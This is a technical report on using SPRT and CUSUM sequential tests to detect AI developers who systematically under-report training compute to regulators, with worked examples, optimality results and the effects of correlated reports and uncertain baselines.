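# Sequential testing of declared training compute: can SPRT and CUSUM monitoring detect systematic under-reporting?

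## Declared training compute and the idea of testing reports in sequence

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computer chips perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed.

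Some laws impose duties on developers whose models exceed a certain amount of training compute, so developers have to tell an authority how much they used. A regulator who receives these figures from the same company over several years may suspect that they are all a little too low. Sequential tests are statistical procedures that can check this by combining evidence from each new report with evidence from earlier ones, and they can raise an alarm after any report. Industrial quality control has used them for decades. Their value for compute figures is less certain because companies report infrequently and nobody outside a company can measure the true amount exactly.

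### What the figure counts and why laws use it

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Developers train it on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, count about two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters. That gives a simple rule: training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, applies the rule to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

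6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

A second way to calculate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved in practice.

Lawmakers like training compute as a measure because it loosely tracks a model's performance, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, since the largest training runs cost millions of dollars. But training compute is a poor measure of danger, and Pistillo and colleagues want regulators to use it only as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Erben and colleagues, the developer of a model above that threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks,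 report incidents and protect the model against attack.

A declaration is the training compute that a developer reports to an authority. The figure depends on the chips and on the rule for which computations count as part of a model's training.

### How a declaration comes out too low

Erben and colleagues point out that developers have a motive to under-report, because a developer whose figure stays below the threshold escapes the duties above it. The motive is strongest close to the threshold. By leaving out a fifth of its compute, a developer can bring a true total of up to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP under a threshold of 10²⁵, while the same omission leaves a model at 5 × 10²⁵ far above it. Between 2018 and 2024 the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year. A developer whose models grow at that pace passes through the range where omitting a fifth helps in about two months.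 Persistent under-reporting by a fifth therefore makes more sense for a developer that trains many models near the threshold, or for one that has to keep new figures consistent with an old false one.

Low figures also have innocent causes. A developer may have to estimate before training is complete, when it can only guess how efficiently its chips will run. The European Commission accepts an error margin of 30 per cent of the reported estimate for such reasons. Honest errors should fall both above and below the true figure, and over many reports they should largely cancel out.

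When a company reads the counting rules in its own favour, the resulting errors do not cancel out across reports. One example is synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out the generation of reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that the preamble to the AI Act lists it among the things to count. A company that follows their reading will declare less every time than one that follows the Commission's, perhaps in good faith and with its reasoning on file.

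A developer might also under-report deliberately, either once or habitually. It might lower the figure for one model that landed just over the threshold and report every other model correctly. Sequential tests help little in that case because only one report carries any evidence. An ordinary check of that report will catch a gross falsehood but probably miss a small one. Persistent under-declaration leaves a small trace in every report, which sequential tests can exploit. However, a developer that habitually interprets the counting rules in its own favour leaves the same trace, so an alarm can justify a request for records and an explanation of the counting method but cannot establish intent.

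A developer may also fail to declare a model at all, which leaves no declared figure to compare. Erben and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. The usual proposal for that case is compute accounting, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes as checking that declared uses account for a high fraction of all the compute a party used. An operator hiding a run from that check would gain by overstating its declared runs, whereas this report is about under-reporting.

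### Residuals, the baseline and six low reports

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes the general point that self-reporting does not replace external verification. To test a declaration, a regulator needs an independent estimate of the same training compute, one that does not rely on the developer's own figure. The residual is the natural logarithm of the declared figure minus the natural logarithm of the independent estimate. It is zero when the two agree and negative when the declaration is lower. Logarithms put large and small models on one scale, so a developer that leaves out 18 per cent of its compute lowers the residual by 0.20 whether the model took 10²³ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

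A residual means little without a baseline, which gives the average and spread of residuals when reports are honest, and how closely each residual resembles the one before. The average for honest reports need not be zero. Chips often repeat some calculations during training to save memory, and the Commission's guidelines permit developers to leave this recomputation out of the compute they declare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the regulator's estimate counts everything the chips did, a truthful report of that run has a residual of about −0.41, and so will the next report if the developer keeps the same method.

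In the following invented series, one developer has declared the training compute of six models, and the regulator has an independent estimate for each.

| Report | Declared (10²⁵ FLOP) | Independent estimate (10²⁵ FLOP) | Residual | Running total of residuals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 | −0.15 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 5.0 | −0.25 | −0.63 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.6 | −0.11 | −0.74 |
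| 5 | 7.0 | 8.9 | −0.24 | −0.98 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 11.1 | −0.21 | −1.19 |

Suppose that honest residuals follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.20, and do not depend on one another. No single report here is then suspicious. An honest developer would produce a residual as low as the third, the lowest of the six, in about one report in nine, and every independent estimate is within 30 per cent of the declared figure. But all six residuals are negative, and they average −0.20. Honest reporting would produce an average that low in only about one in 130 series of six reports.

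### Checking each report, waiting, or testing in sequence

A regulator can flag an honest developer (a false alarm) or fail to flag one that under-declares (a missed detection). Stricter limits on the residuals reduce missed detections but increase false alarms, so any fair comparison of methods has to hold the rate of one error fixed.

Checking each report separately is a poor way to detect small, steady shortfalls. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator compare a developer's hardware-based figure with its parameter-based one, and count a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. A developer could omit half its compute from both figures and stay well inside that limit. A tighter limit would cause more false alarms. In the toy setting, if the regulator flags any residual so low that an honest report would reach it only one time in twenty, an honest developer has a 26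 per cent chance of at least one flag over six reports. To cut that chance to 5 per cent, the regulator must ignore every declaration that falls less than about 38 per cent short of the estimate. A developer that leaves out 18 per cent every time would then have about a 60 per cent chance of passing all six checks.

Pooling reports makes under-reporting much easier to detect. If the regulator waits for six reports and tests their average, again with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it misses the same developer only about 21 per cent of the time. But at two declared models a year, six reports take about three years, and the regulator has no official result until then, even if the first four reports are strikingly low. Nor can it simply apply the same test after each new declaration, because every extra test gives an honest developer another chance of being wrongly flagged.

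A sequential test lets the regulator check the evidence after every report. Before the first report arrives, the regulator sets boundaries wide enough to keep the overall rate of false alarms at the chosen level, however many times it checks. After each report, it updates a running measure of the evidence and compares it with the boundaries. The test ends early if the measure crosses a boundary, and otherwise the regulator waits for another report.

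Two such procedures matter most. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) compares two specific hypotheses, for instance that a developer declares all its training compute and that it leaves out 18 per cent. After each report, the regulator calculates how much better one hypothesis fits all the residuals so far, and accepts it once the difference is large enough. E. S. Page's cumulative sum (CUSUM) procedure suits a developer that reports honestly for a while and then stops. The regulator adds up the shortfalls beyond a small allowance, resets the total to zero whenever good reports would make it negative, and raises an alarm when it crosses a boundary. Because of the reset, years of honest declarations cannot build up a surplus that hides later false ones. *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016) cites Page's observation that a CUSUM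 is equivalent to a series of SPRTs. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) describes an early medical use, in which Steiner and colleagues used a CUSUM to track whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had moved away from an acceptable baseline.

Neither test appears to have been applied to declarations of training compute in published work. The closest studies monitor electricity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power draw of a data centre whose operator declares that it only runs finished models for users, and tested that declaration against the alternative of hidden training. The most effective disguise concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate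 of 0.1 per cent per run. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, monitored a single real chip, using an alarm triggered when three out of five consecutive five-second windows look unlike the declared work. It caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared work, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These results support the idea that repeated weak evidence can become strong, but they apply only partly to declarations. Both monitors check what kind of work the chips are doing, and neither adds up FLOP. They also have far more data than a regulator would. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, while a regulator might wait decades for that many declarations from one company.

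### Correlated reports and a poorly known baseline

The odds of 1 in 130 for the toy series rested on two assumptions that real declarations are unlikely to satisfy.

One assumption was that the residuals are independent. Successive declarations from one developer often share a reading of the rules, a type of chip and a method of calculation, and the regulator may use the same guess about chip efficiency in successive estimates. An error in one residual then tends to recur in the next. If the correlation between neighbouring residuals is 0.5 and halves with each further step, six reports hold about as much information as two and a half independent ones. The chance that an honest developer produces an average as low as the one in the table then rises from 1 in 130 to about 1 in 18.

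The other assumption, that the regulator knows the honest average, matters more. Suppose its estimates all contain the same error, of unknown size with a standard deviation of 0.20, because it has misjudged the efficiency of this developer's chips or counts operations that the rules leave out. Even with no other source of correlation, the chance of an honest developer having an average this low would be about 18 per cent. More reports barely help because the same error affects them all. With a hundred reports and the same average, the chance would still be about 16 per cent.

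The regulator can learn the baseline from the developer's past reports only if those reports were honest. Kimpson measured how well the electrical monitor works when an operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records normal work. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one disguised run to zero, and the monitor gave no sign of failure on declared work. A developer that has left out the same fifth since its first declaration would corrupt the baseline in the same way, so its later residuals would show no departure from it.

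## Mathematical results when reports are independent and the baseline is known

The results below assume that residuals are independent and normally distributed, and that the regulator knows their mean and spread under honest reporting. The numbers are therefore close to a best case.

The calculations use one base example, in which a developer either declares all its training compute or omits 20 per cent every time (m = 0.20). Honest residuals have a mean of zero and a standard deviation (σ) of 0.3, so about two-thirds of honest declarations fall between 26 per cent below the independent estimate and 35 per cent above it. Omitting 20 per cent lowers the mean residual to ln(0.8) = −0.223. The regulator accepts a 5 per cent chance of flagging an honest developer (α) and a 10 per cent chance of clearing one that under-declares (β).

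### How the SPRT weighs a report

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the SPRT. Its measure of fit is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a residual if the developer under-declares divided by its probability if the developer is honest. Write δ for the drop in the mean residual, here 0.223. For a residual r, the normal distribution gives

ln(likelihood ratio) = [r² − (r + δ)²] / 2σ² = −(δ/σ²) × (r + δ/2)

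In the base example, the log-likelihood ratio for a report with residual r is −2.48 × (r + 0.112). A residual of −0.112, halfway between the two means, favours neither hypothesis. A residual of −0.40 contributes +0.71, because it is about twice as probable under under-declaration as under honest reporting. A declaration that matches the estimate exactly contributes −0.28. Because the reports are independent, their log-likelihood ratios add, so the regulator only has to keep a running total.

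The boundaries follow from a short argument, which *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives in full. Suppose the regulator finds under-declaration when the likelihood ratio reaches some value B. Any series of residuals that ends this way is at least B times as probable under under-declaration as under honesty. Together these series have probability 1 − β if the developer under-declares, so they have probability at most (1 − β)/B if it is honest. Setting this limit equal to α gives B = (1 − β)/α. The same reasoning gives β/(1 − α) for the lower boundary. In logarithms:

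upper boundary: ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89

lower boundary: ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25

The regulator finds under-declaration if the running total reaches 2.89, accepts honesty if it falls to −2.25, and otherwise waits for the next report.

### A simulated series worked by hand

The digits of π can supply random errors that anyone can reproduce. Adding 0.5 to each pair of decimals (14, 15, 92 and so on) and dividing by 100 gives a probability, and the standard normal quantile at that probability is the error. The pair 14 becomes 0.145, which gives an error of −1.058. Multiplying this by 0.3 and subtracting 0.223 gives a residual of −0.54 for a developer that leaves out 20 per cent.

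| Report | Residual | Contribution | Running total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −0.54 | +1.06 | 1.06 |
| 2 | −0.53 | +1.04 | 2.10 |
| 3 | +0.21 | −0.80 | 1.30 |
| 4 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 1.27 |
| 5 | −0.33 | +0.54 | 1.82 |
| 6 | +0.15 | −0.65 | 1.17 |
| 7 | +0.02 | −0.33 | 0.84 |
| 8 | −0.36 | +0.62 | 1.46 |
| 9 | −0.31 | +0.49 | 1.95 |
| 10 | −0.25 | +0.34 | 2.29 |
| 11 | −0.41 | +0.74 | 3.03 |

The first two declarations are very low and take the total most of the way to the upper boundary of 2.89. Three of the next five exceed the estimate, and the total falls to 0.84. It then rises with each of the next four reports and crosses the boundary at the eleventh report.

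### How many reports the test needs

Each report adds δ²/2σ² = 0.277 to the total on average if the developer under-declares, and subtracts the same amount if it is honest. Wald's identity links this average to the length of the test: the expected total at the end equals the expected number of reports multiplied by the average contribution of one report. If the total always stopped exactly on a boundary, an under-declaring developer would finish at 2.89 with probability 0.90 and at −2.25 with probability 0.10. An honest developer would finish at 2.89 with probability 0.05 and at −2.25 with probability 0.95. The expected number of reports is therefore

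if the developer under-declares: [0.90 × 2.89 + 0.10 × (−2.25)] / 0.277 ≈ 8.6

if the developer is honest: [0.05 × 2.89 + 0.95 × (−2.25)] / (−0.277) ≈ 7.2

For the same error rates, a test that fixes the number of reports in advance needs 16 reports, rounded up from [(1.645 + 1.282) × σ/δ]² = 15.5. A standard normal variable has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 1.645 and a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 1.282.

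In practice the total jumps past a boundary, as it did at report 11, and this overshoot makes the test longer and more accurate than calculated with the formulas. A standard correction treats each boundary as 0.58 standard deviations of a single contribution further out. The expected numbers of reports then rise to about 10.6 and 9.0, while the error rates fall to about 3.4 per cent for false alarms and 6.6 per cent for missed detections. A fixed-size test with those lower error rates would need about 20 reports, so the SPRT still needs only about half as many.

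Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated this saving for evidence that arrives continuously, with no overshoot. If the two error rates are equal, the SPRT reduces the average amount of data by between 36 and 75 per cent. The saving is 51 per cent when both rates are 5 per cent and grows slowly as the rates fall, reaching 70 per cent at about two in ten million. If the error rates are unequal, the saving has no guaranteed minimum. In the base example, the saving calculated from the uncorrected formulas is about 45 per cent for a developer that under-declares and 53 per cent for an honest one.

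Doerks and colleagues also show that the amount of data needed rises with the inverse square of the signal-to-noise ratio, here δ/σ. This ratio affects how much data a regulator needs far more than the choice of test does. If the developer under-reports by 10 per cent instead of 20, and the regulator redesigns the test to match, the SPRT needs about 39 reports to catch it and a fixed-size test needs 70. Halving σ would cut all these numbers to about a quarter.

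The number of reports an SPRT needs also varies widely around the average. The test ends with probability one, but there is no upper limit on how many reports it can take. With the correction for overshoot, about 18 per cent of under-declaring developers and 13 per cent of honest ones would still have no verdict after 16 reports, when the fixed-size test would have finished. A regulator that sets a deadline has to accept somewhat higher error rates or a longer average wait.

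### Why no other test does better on average

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, compared an SPRT with any other test whose two error probabilities are no larger. They proved that the other test needs at least as many reports on average, both when the developer is honest and when it under-declares. The lecture notes describe this as unexpectedly strong, because one might expect a test to reach verdicts on honest developers faster by taking longer over dishonest ones.

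The proof assigns a penalty to each observation and each wrong verdict, then shows that the rule with the lowest expected total penalty is an SPRT. A test with no larger error probabilities and fewer observations on average would have a lower expected total, so no such test can exist. *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Skibinsky, 1963) fills gaps in the original argument, including a missing proof that the best rule always stops.

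The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, which is one of two that the regulator can specify completely. For declarations, the regulator would have to know the honest mean, σ and the exact fraction omitted. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Change, dependence, and discovery* that the proof fails for correlated observations. The next section covers that case and errors in the baseline.

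### When under-declaration starts at an unknown date

The SPRT suits cases in which a developer has been either honest or dishonest throughout. One example is a developer that has read the counting rules in its own favour since its first declaration, provided that the baseline does not come from its own reports. But a developer may also start under-reporting after several honest declarations, perhaps because a new model has come close to a threshold. The earlier reports then count as evidence of honesty, and the SPRT may accept the hypothesis of honesty and stop just as the false reports begin.

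Page's solution, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), was to restart the SPRT each time it accepts honesty. He also suggested a lower boundary of zero, so that the test restarts as soon as the evidence leans towards honesty. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, shows how this reduces to a simple formula. Write x_t for the shortfall in report t, measured in standard deviations: x_t = −r_t/σ when the honest mean is zero. Dividing the SPRT's contributions by δ/σ gives

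S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with S_0 = 0

Here k is the allowance for each report and h is the boundary at which the regulator raises an alarm. In this derivation k equals δ/2σ, half the shift the regulator wants to detect, because a shortfall of that size fits both hypotheses equally well. Raising h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower.

A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 4, which suits a shift of one standard deviation. With σ = 0.3, that shift means leaving out 26 per cent of training compute. The next table uses the same digits of π, but the developer reports honestly six times and leaves out 20 per cent from the seventh report on.

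| Report | Residual | SPRT running total | CUSUM (S_t) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −0.32 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| 3 | +0.43 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.12 | −0.93 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.11 | −0.94 | 0 |
| 6 | +0.38 | −2.16 | 0 |
| 7 | +0.02 | −2.48: accepts honesty | 0 |
| 8 | −0.36 | – | 0.70 |
| 9 | −0.31 | – | 1.23 |
| 10 | −0.25 | – | 1.57 |
| 11 | −0.41 | – | 2.43 |
| 12 | −0.27 | – | 2.83 |
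| 13 | −0.31 | – | 3.37 |
| 14 | −0.36 | – | 4.07: alarm |

The SPRT clears the developer at report 7, the first false one. The CUSUM resets to zero at report 3, stays there through report 7, and raises an alarm at report 14, the eighth false report.

The CUSUM would also detect under-declaration that began with the first report. In the earlier series it reaches its boundary at report 14, three reports after the SPRT. Unlike the SPRT, it never leads to a conclusion that the developer is honest. A CUSUM near zero means only that recent reports contain little evidence of a shortfall.

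### In what sense the CUSUM is optimal

Statisticians describe an SPRT by its two error probabilities. A CUSUM left running indefinitely would eventually flag even an honest developer, so they describe it by its average run length, the expected number of reports before an alarm. The average run length should be long under honest reporting and short once under-declaration begins.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, made this trade-off precise. He defined a procedure's worst-case delay as the longest expected delay between the start of under-declaration and the alarm, across every possible start date and every possible series of honest residuals before it. The best procedure minimizes this delay while keeping the average run length under honest reporting above a chosen minimum.

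Lorden built change-detection procedures out of one-sided hypothesis tests, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes, and proved that the CUSUM approaches the best possible delay as the required average time between false alarms grows without limit. That result would be of limited use to a regulator that receives only a few reports a year. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that the CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion, however short an average time the regulator chooses. The theorem still requires independent residuals and known distributions before and after the change.

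*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) notes that Lorden's criterion is pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful honest residuals. For a CUSUM, these are residuals that leave the sum at zero just before the change. Pollak proposed a milder criterion, which still takes the worst starting date but averages over the residuals before it. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), the CUSUM and a rival method, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, are both asymptotically optimal under Pollak's criterion as false alarms become rare. Lorden's criterion makes some sense for compute declarations, because a developer that can guess the regulator's estimates could wait until the CUSUM is at zero before it starts to under-declare.

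### Average run lengths and smaller omissions

SAS, a statistical software company, publishes average run lengths for many combinations of k and h. The values below are for k = 0.5 and h = 4, in a one-sided test for shortfalls. The middle column expresses each shift as a share of training compute at σ = 0.3.

| Mean shortfall (standard deviations) | Share of compute left out | Average reports until alarm |
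|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 335.4 |
| 0.25 | 7% | 77.1 |
| 0.50 | 14% | 26.7 |
| 0.75 | 20% | 13.3 |
| 1.00 | 26% | 8.4 |
| 1.50 | 36% | 4.8 |
| 2.00 | 45% | 3.3 |

These figures assume that the sum starts at zero, so for a dishonest developer they are also Lorden's worst-case delays. An honest developer that makes two declarations a year would wait about 168 years on average for a false alarm, but a regulator that monitors 20 such developers would see one about every eight years. Even over 20 reports, an honest developer has roughly a one in twenty chance of an alarm. If the regulator ran a second CUSUM to look for over-declaration, the average number of reports between false alarms would halve to 168.

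A developer that leaves out 26 per cent, the one-standard-deviation shift this test is designed to detect, triggers an alarm after 8.4 reports on average. With a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, the average delay rises to 26.7 reports. The average shortfall then equals the allowance k, so the sum has no upward trend and reaches the boundary only through a run of low residuals. With smaller shifts, the sum tends to fall between such runs, and detection takes 77 reports on average at 0.25 standard deviations.

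An SPRT has a similar weakness when the developer omits less than the test was designed to detect. Suppose the regulator designs it for an omission of 20 per cent and the developer leaves out 10 per cent. The average residual then lies almost exactly halfway between the two hypotheses, so the running total has almost no trend. The regulator detects the under-declaration only about 40 per cent of the time and otherwise accepts the developer as honest. With the correction for overshoot, a verdict takes about 16 reports on average, longer than under either hypothesis. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Sequential probability ratio test* states that this average can exceed the length of a fixed-size test. It does not at the error rates in the base example, but at error rates of one in a thousand the SPRT would need about 25 per cent more reports than a fixed-size test in the halfway case.

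Lorden later devised the 2-SPRT for this problem. It runs two one-sided SPRTs at once, each testing one of the original hypotheses against a value in between, and stops as soon as either rejects its original hypothesis. With a suitable intermediate value, it comes close to minimising the longest average wait as the error rates become small.

A regulator using a CUSUM can lower k instead. With k = 0.25, a standard approximation gives a boundary of about 6.5 for the same rate of false alarms. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation then takes about 23 reports instead of 27, while detecting one of a full standard deviation takes 9.4 instead of 8.4. The two designs perform almost equally well for the 20 per cent omission in the base example, so the regulator does not need to guess the size of the omission exactly.

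Lowering k helps much less against very small omissions. Even with k = 0.25, the CUSUM would need about 59 reports on average to detect a developer that leaves out 7 per cent of its training compute. At two reports a year, that would take roughly 30 years.

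## Mathematical results when reports are correlated and the baseline is uncertain

A first-order autoregression is the simplest model of a developer whose residuals resemble one another. Each residual keeps a fixed fraction φ of the previous one and adds a fresh error. With an honest mean of zero:

r_t = φ × r_(t−1) + ε_t

The correlation between neighbouring residuals is then φ, between residuals two reports apart φ², and so on. For the residuals to have standard deviation σ, the fresh errors must have standard deviation σ√(1 − φ²). At φ = 0.5 and σ = 0.3, if an honest developer's current residual is −0.40, the next one will have a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.26.

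Bennedsen (2021), in *Designing a statistical procedure for monitoring global carbon dioxide emissions*, found that this model adequately describes the yearly gap between reported emissions and the carbon that the atmosphere, oceans and land appear to have absorbed. Nobody has published a value of φ for compute declarations, so the calculations below use 0.35, 0.5 and 0.8.

### How much information correlation removes

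If reports are independent, the variance of the sum of n residuals is nσ². Correlation adds a term for every pair of reports. In a long series, each report contributes

σ² × (1 + 2φ + 2φ² + 2φ³ + …) = σ² × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

Correlation inflates the variance of the average by a factor of (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is 2.1 at φ = 0.35, 3 at φ = 0.5 and 9 at φ = 0.8. At φ = 0.5, a regulator therefore needs about three times as many reports to estimate the average as precisely as it could from independent reports. The factor is slightly smaller in short series, because the first and last reports have fewer neighbours.

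The next table applies this to the base example, in which a developer leaves out 20 per cent and σ is 0.3. The third column gives the true false-alarm rate if the regulator ignores correlation and uses the fixed-size test of 16 reports, believing the rate is 5 per cent. The last column gives the number of reports a corrected test needs to keep false alarms at 5 per cent and missed detections at 10 per cent.

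| Autocorrelation (φ) | Variance inflation | False alarms if ignored | Reports needed if corrected |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 16 |
| 0.35 | 2.1 | 12% | 32 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 16% | 46 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 26% | 135 |

More frequent reporting may add little information. Suppose the correlation between residuals fades with time, from 0.71 for reports three months apart to 0.5 for reports six months apart. Going from two reports a year to four would then give the regulator only about 3 per cent more information about the average residual.

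Correlation also makes false alarms more frequent in a CUSUM, because a chance run of low residuals lasts longer when one low residual makes the next more likely to be low. According to Chin and Apley (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, Johnson and Bagshaw (1974) approximated the average run length of a CUSUM with no allowance by the square of the boundary divided by the long-run variance. For a high boundary, a correlation of 0.5 therefore cuts the average time between false alarms to about a third.

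The formula is less accurate with an allowance and a low boundary. For the CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4, a rough calculation suggests that a correlation of 0.5 shortens an honest developer's average run length from 335 reports to between 60 and 70. A regulator monitoring 20 honest developers that each file two declarations a year would then see a false alarm about every year and a half instead of every eight years.

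*The Effect of Serial-Correlation on Tests for Parameter Change at Unknown Time* (Tang and MacNeill, 1993) showed that slow-moving noise raises the false-alarm rate of tests for a change, while other patterns of correlation make the tests less able to detect one. Compute residuals are probably slow-moving, since their errors tend to recur from one report to the next.

### Widening the boundary or testing prediction errors

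One repair is to keep the CUSUM and raise its boundary. Johnson and Bagshaw's correction multiplies the boundary by the square root of the variance inflation, or 1.73 at φ = 0.5, which suits a CUSUM without an allowance. If the regulator uses a fixed allowance and wants false alarms to be very rare, the boundary has to rise almost in proportion to the variance inflation itself. Under-declaration still raises the sum at the same rate, so detection takes correspondingly longer.

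The other fix is to remove the correlation before testing. The regulator predicts each residual from the previous one and monitors the prediction error, e_t = r_t − φ × r_(t−1). (Papers on quality control call these errors "residuals", which means something else here.) If the model is right, the prediction errors for an honest developer are independent, and the boundaries from the previous section apply to them directly.

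However, the prediction also absorbs most of the under-declaration. Suppose that a developer begins to under-declare and lowers its mean residual by δ. The first prediction error contains the whole shift, because the regulator based its prediction on an honest report. From the second false report on, the prediction already includes φδ of the shift, and only (1 − φ)δ remains in the error. Wieringa (1998), in *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data*, derived the resulting ratio of signal to noise:

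(1 − φ)δ / [σ√(1 − φ²)] = (δ/σ) × √[(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)]

The evidence in each report depends on the square of this ratio, so it falls by a factor equal to the variance inflation. In the base example with φ = 0.5, the lasting shift in the prediction errors is 0.112 instead of 0.223. The errors also have a smaller standard deviation than the residuals, 0.26 instead of 0.3, but that makes up for little of the loss. By the uncorrected formulas, an SPRT needs about 25 reports to detect this developer, compared with 8.6 when reports are independent.

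No better correction can recover this loss, because these correlated reports hold less information about a constant shift than the same number of independent reports would. A regulator that knows φ can reconstruct the whole series from the first residual and the prediction errors, so their joint likelihood ratio equals that of the original series.

The first prediction error after a developer changes its behaviour reflects the full shift, which gives the regulator one good chance to detect the change. At φ = 0.5 in the base example, that error moves by 0.86 standard deviations, and later ones move by 0.43. This helps little when the shift is small. Chin and Apley simulated a chart that averages prediction errors, giving the most weight to recent ones, and set it so that false alarms came once in 500 observations. When the shift was half the standard deviation of the fresh errors, the chart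 took 28 observations on average to detect it in independent data. It took 354 at φ = 0.9, where only a tenth of the shift remained in the prediction errors after the first observation.

Wieringa compared the two repairs for charts that judge each observation separately. When the correlation was positive, as it usually is in practice, adjusted limits worked better than prediction errors, and a hybrid worked better still. The hybrid adds a fraction φ of a recent average back to each prediction error, which restores much of the lost shift. At φ = 0.9, the best version in the simulations still needed 67 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 44 for an ordinary chart with independent data. The ranking does not carry over directly to a CUSUM, because a CUSUM already pools evidence from several reports.

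Both repairs also require the regulator to know φ. Prediction errors are uncorrelated only if the fitted model is exactly right, as Byrd (1980) points out in *A Review of CUSUM Sequential Control Procedures*, and Chin and Apley count sensitivity to model errors among the most serious weaknesses of these charts. *Reaction times of monitoring schemes for ARMA time series* (2015) favours prediction errors partly because they avoid the need to estimate the long-run variance (the sum of the covariances at all lags), which is difficult. Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2009) do estimate it, from training data, in *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart*.

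Factories can collect a lot of such data, but a regulator might have ten declarations from one developer after five years. When the true value of φ is 0.5, the usual estimate from ten reports has a standard error of about 0.27. The estimate is also about 0.25 too low on average, because the regulator estimates the mean from the same reports. A regulator that used an estimate of 0.25 would apply a variance inflation of 1.7 when the true figure is 3.

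### Estimating the baseline from a short honest period

The regulator also has to estimate the mean residual under honest reporting. Suppose a trusted auditor confirms a developer's first n₀ declarations, and the regulator uses their average residual as the baseline. This removes any constant error in the independent estimates, because that error shifts the baseline and the later residuals by the same amount. But the average of a few residuals is uncertain, and its error enters every later comparison.

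With independent reports, the variance of the difference between the average of n later residuals and the baseline is σ²(1/n + 1/n₀). The fixed-size test in the base example needed 15.5 reports when the baseline was known exactly. It now requires

1/n + 1/n₀ ≤ 1/15.5

To detect an omission of 20 per cent at the chosen error rates, the regulator needs 32 later reports if the baseline has 30 confirmed reports, and 69 if it has 20. If the baseline has 15 or fewer, no number of later reports is enough. If φ is 0.5, the baseline needs more than 46 confirmed reports, roughly three times as many, for detection to be possible.

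An uncertain baseline also makes a CUSUM's false-alarm rate unreliable. With 16 independent reports in the baseline, the estimated mean has a standard error of 0.25σ. About one honest developer in six will have a baseline that is too high by at least that much, which makes its later declarations look low. Given the run lengths in the previous section, such a developer triggers a false alarm after an average of at most 77 reports, while the regulator expects an average of 335.

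Errors in the estimated spread cause similar problems. Lombard and van Zyl (2017), in *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs*, avoid them with a self-starting CUSUM, which needs no baseline period. After each report, the regulator ranks the new residual's absolute value among those of all residuals so far, then gives the rank the residual's sign. If honest residuals are independent and symmetric around zero, every rank is equally likely, and so are both signs. The false-alarm rate is therefore correct whatever the distribution's spread and shape.

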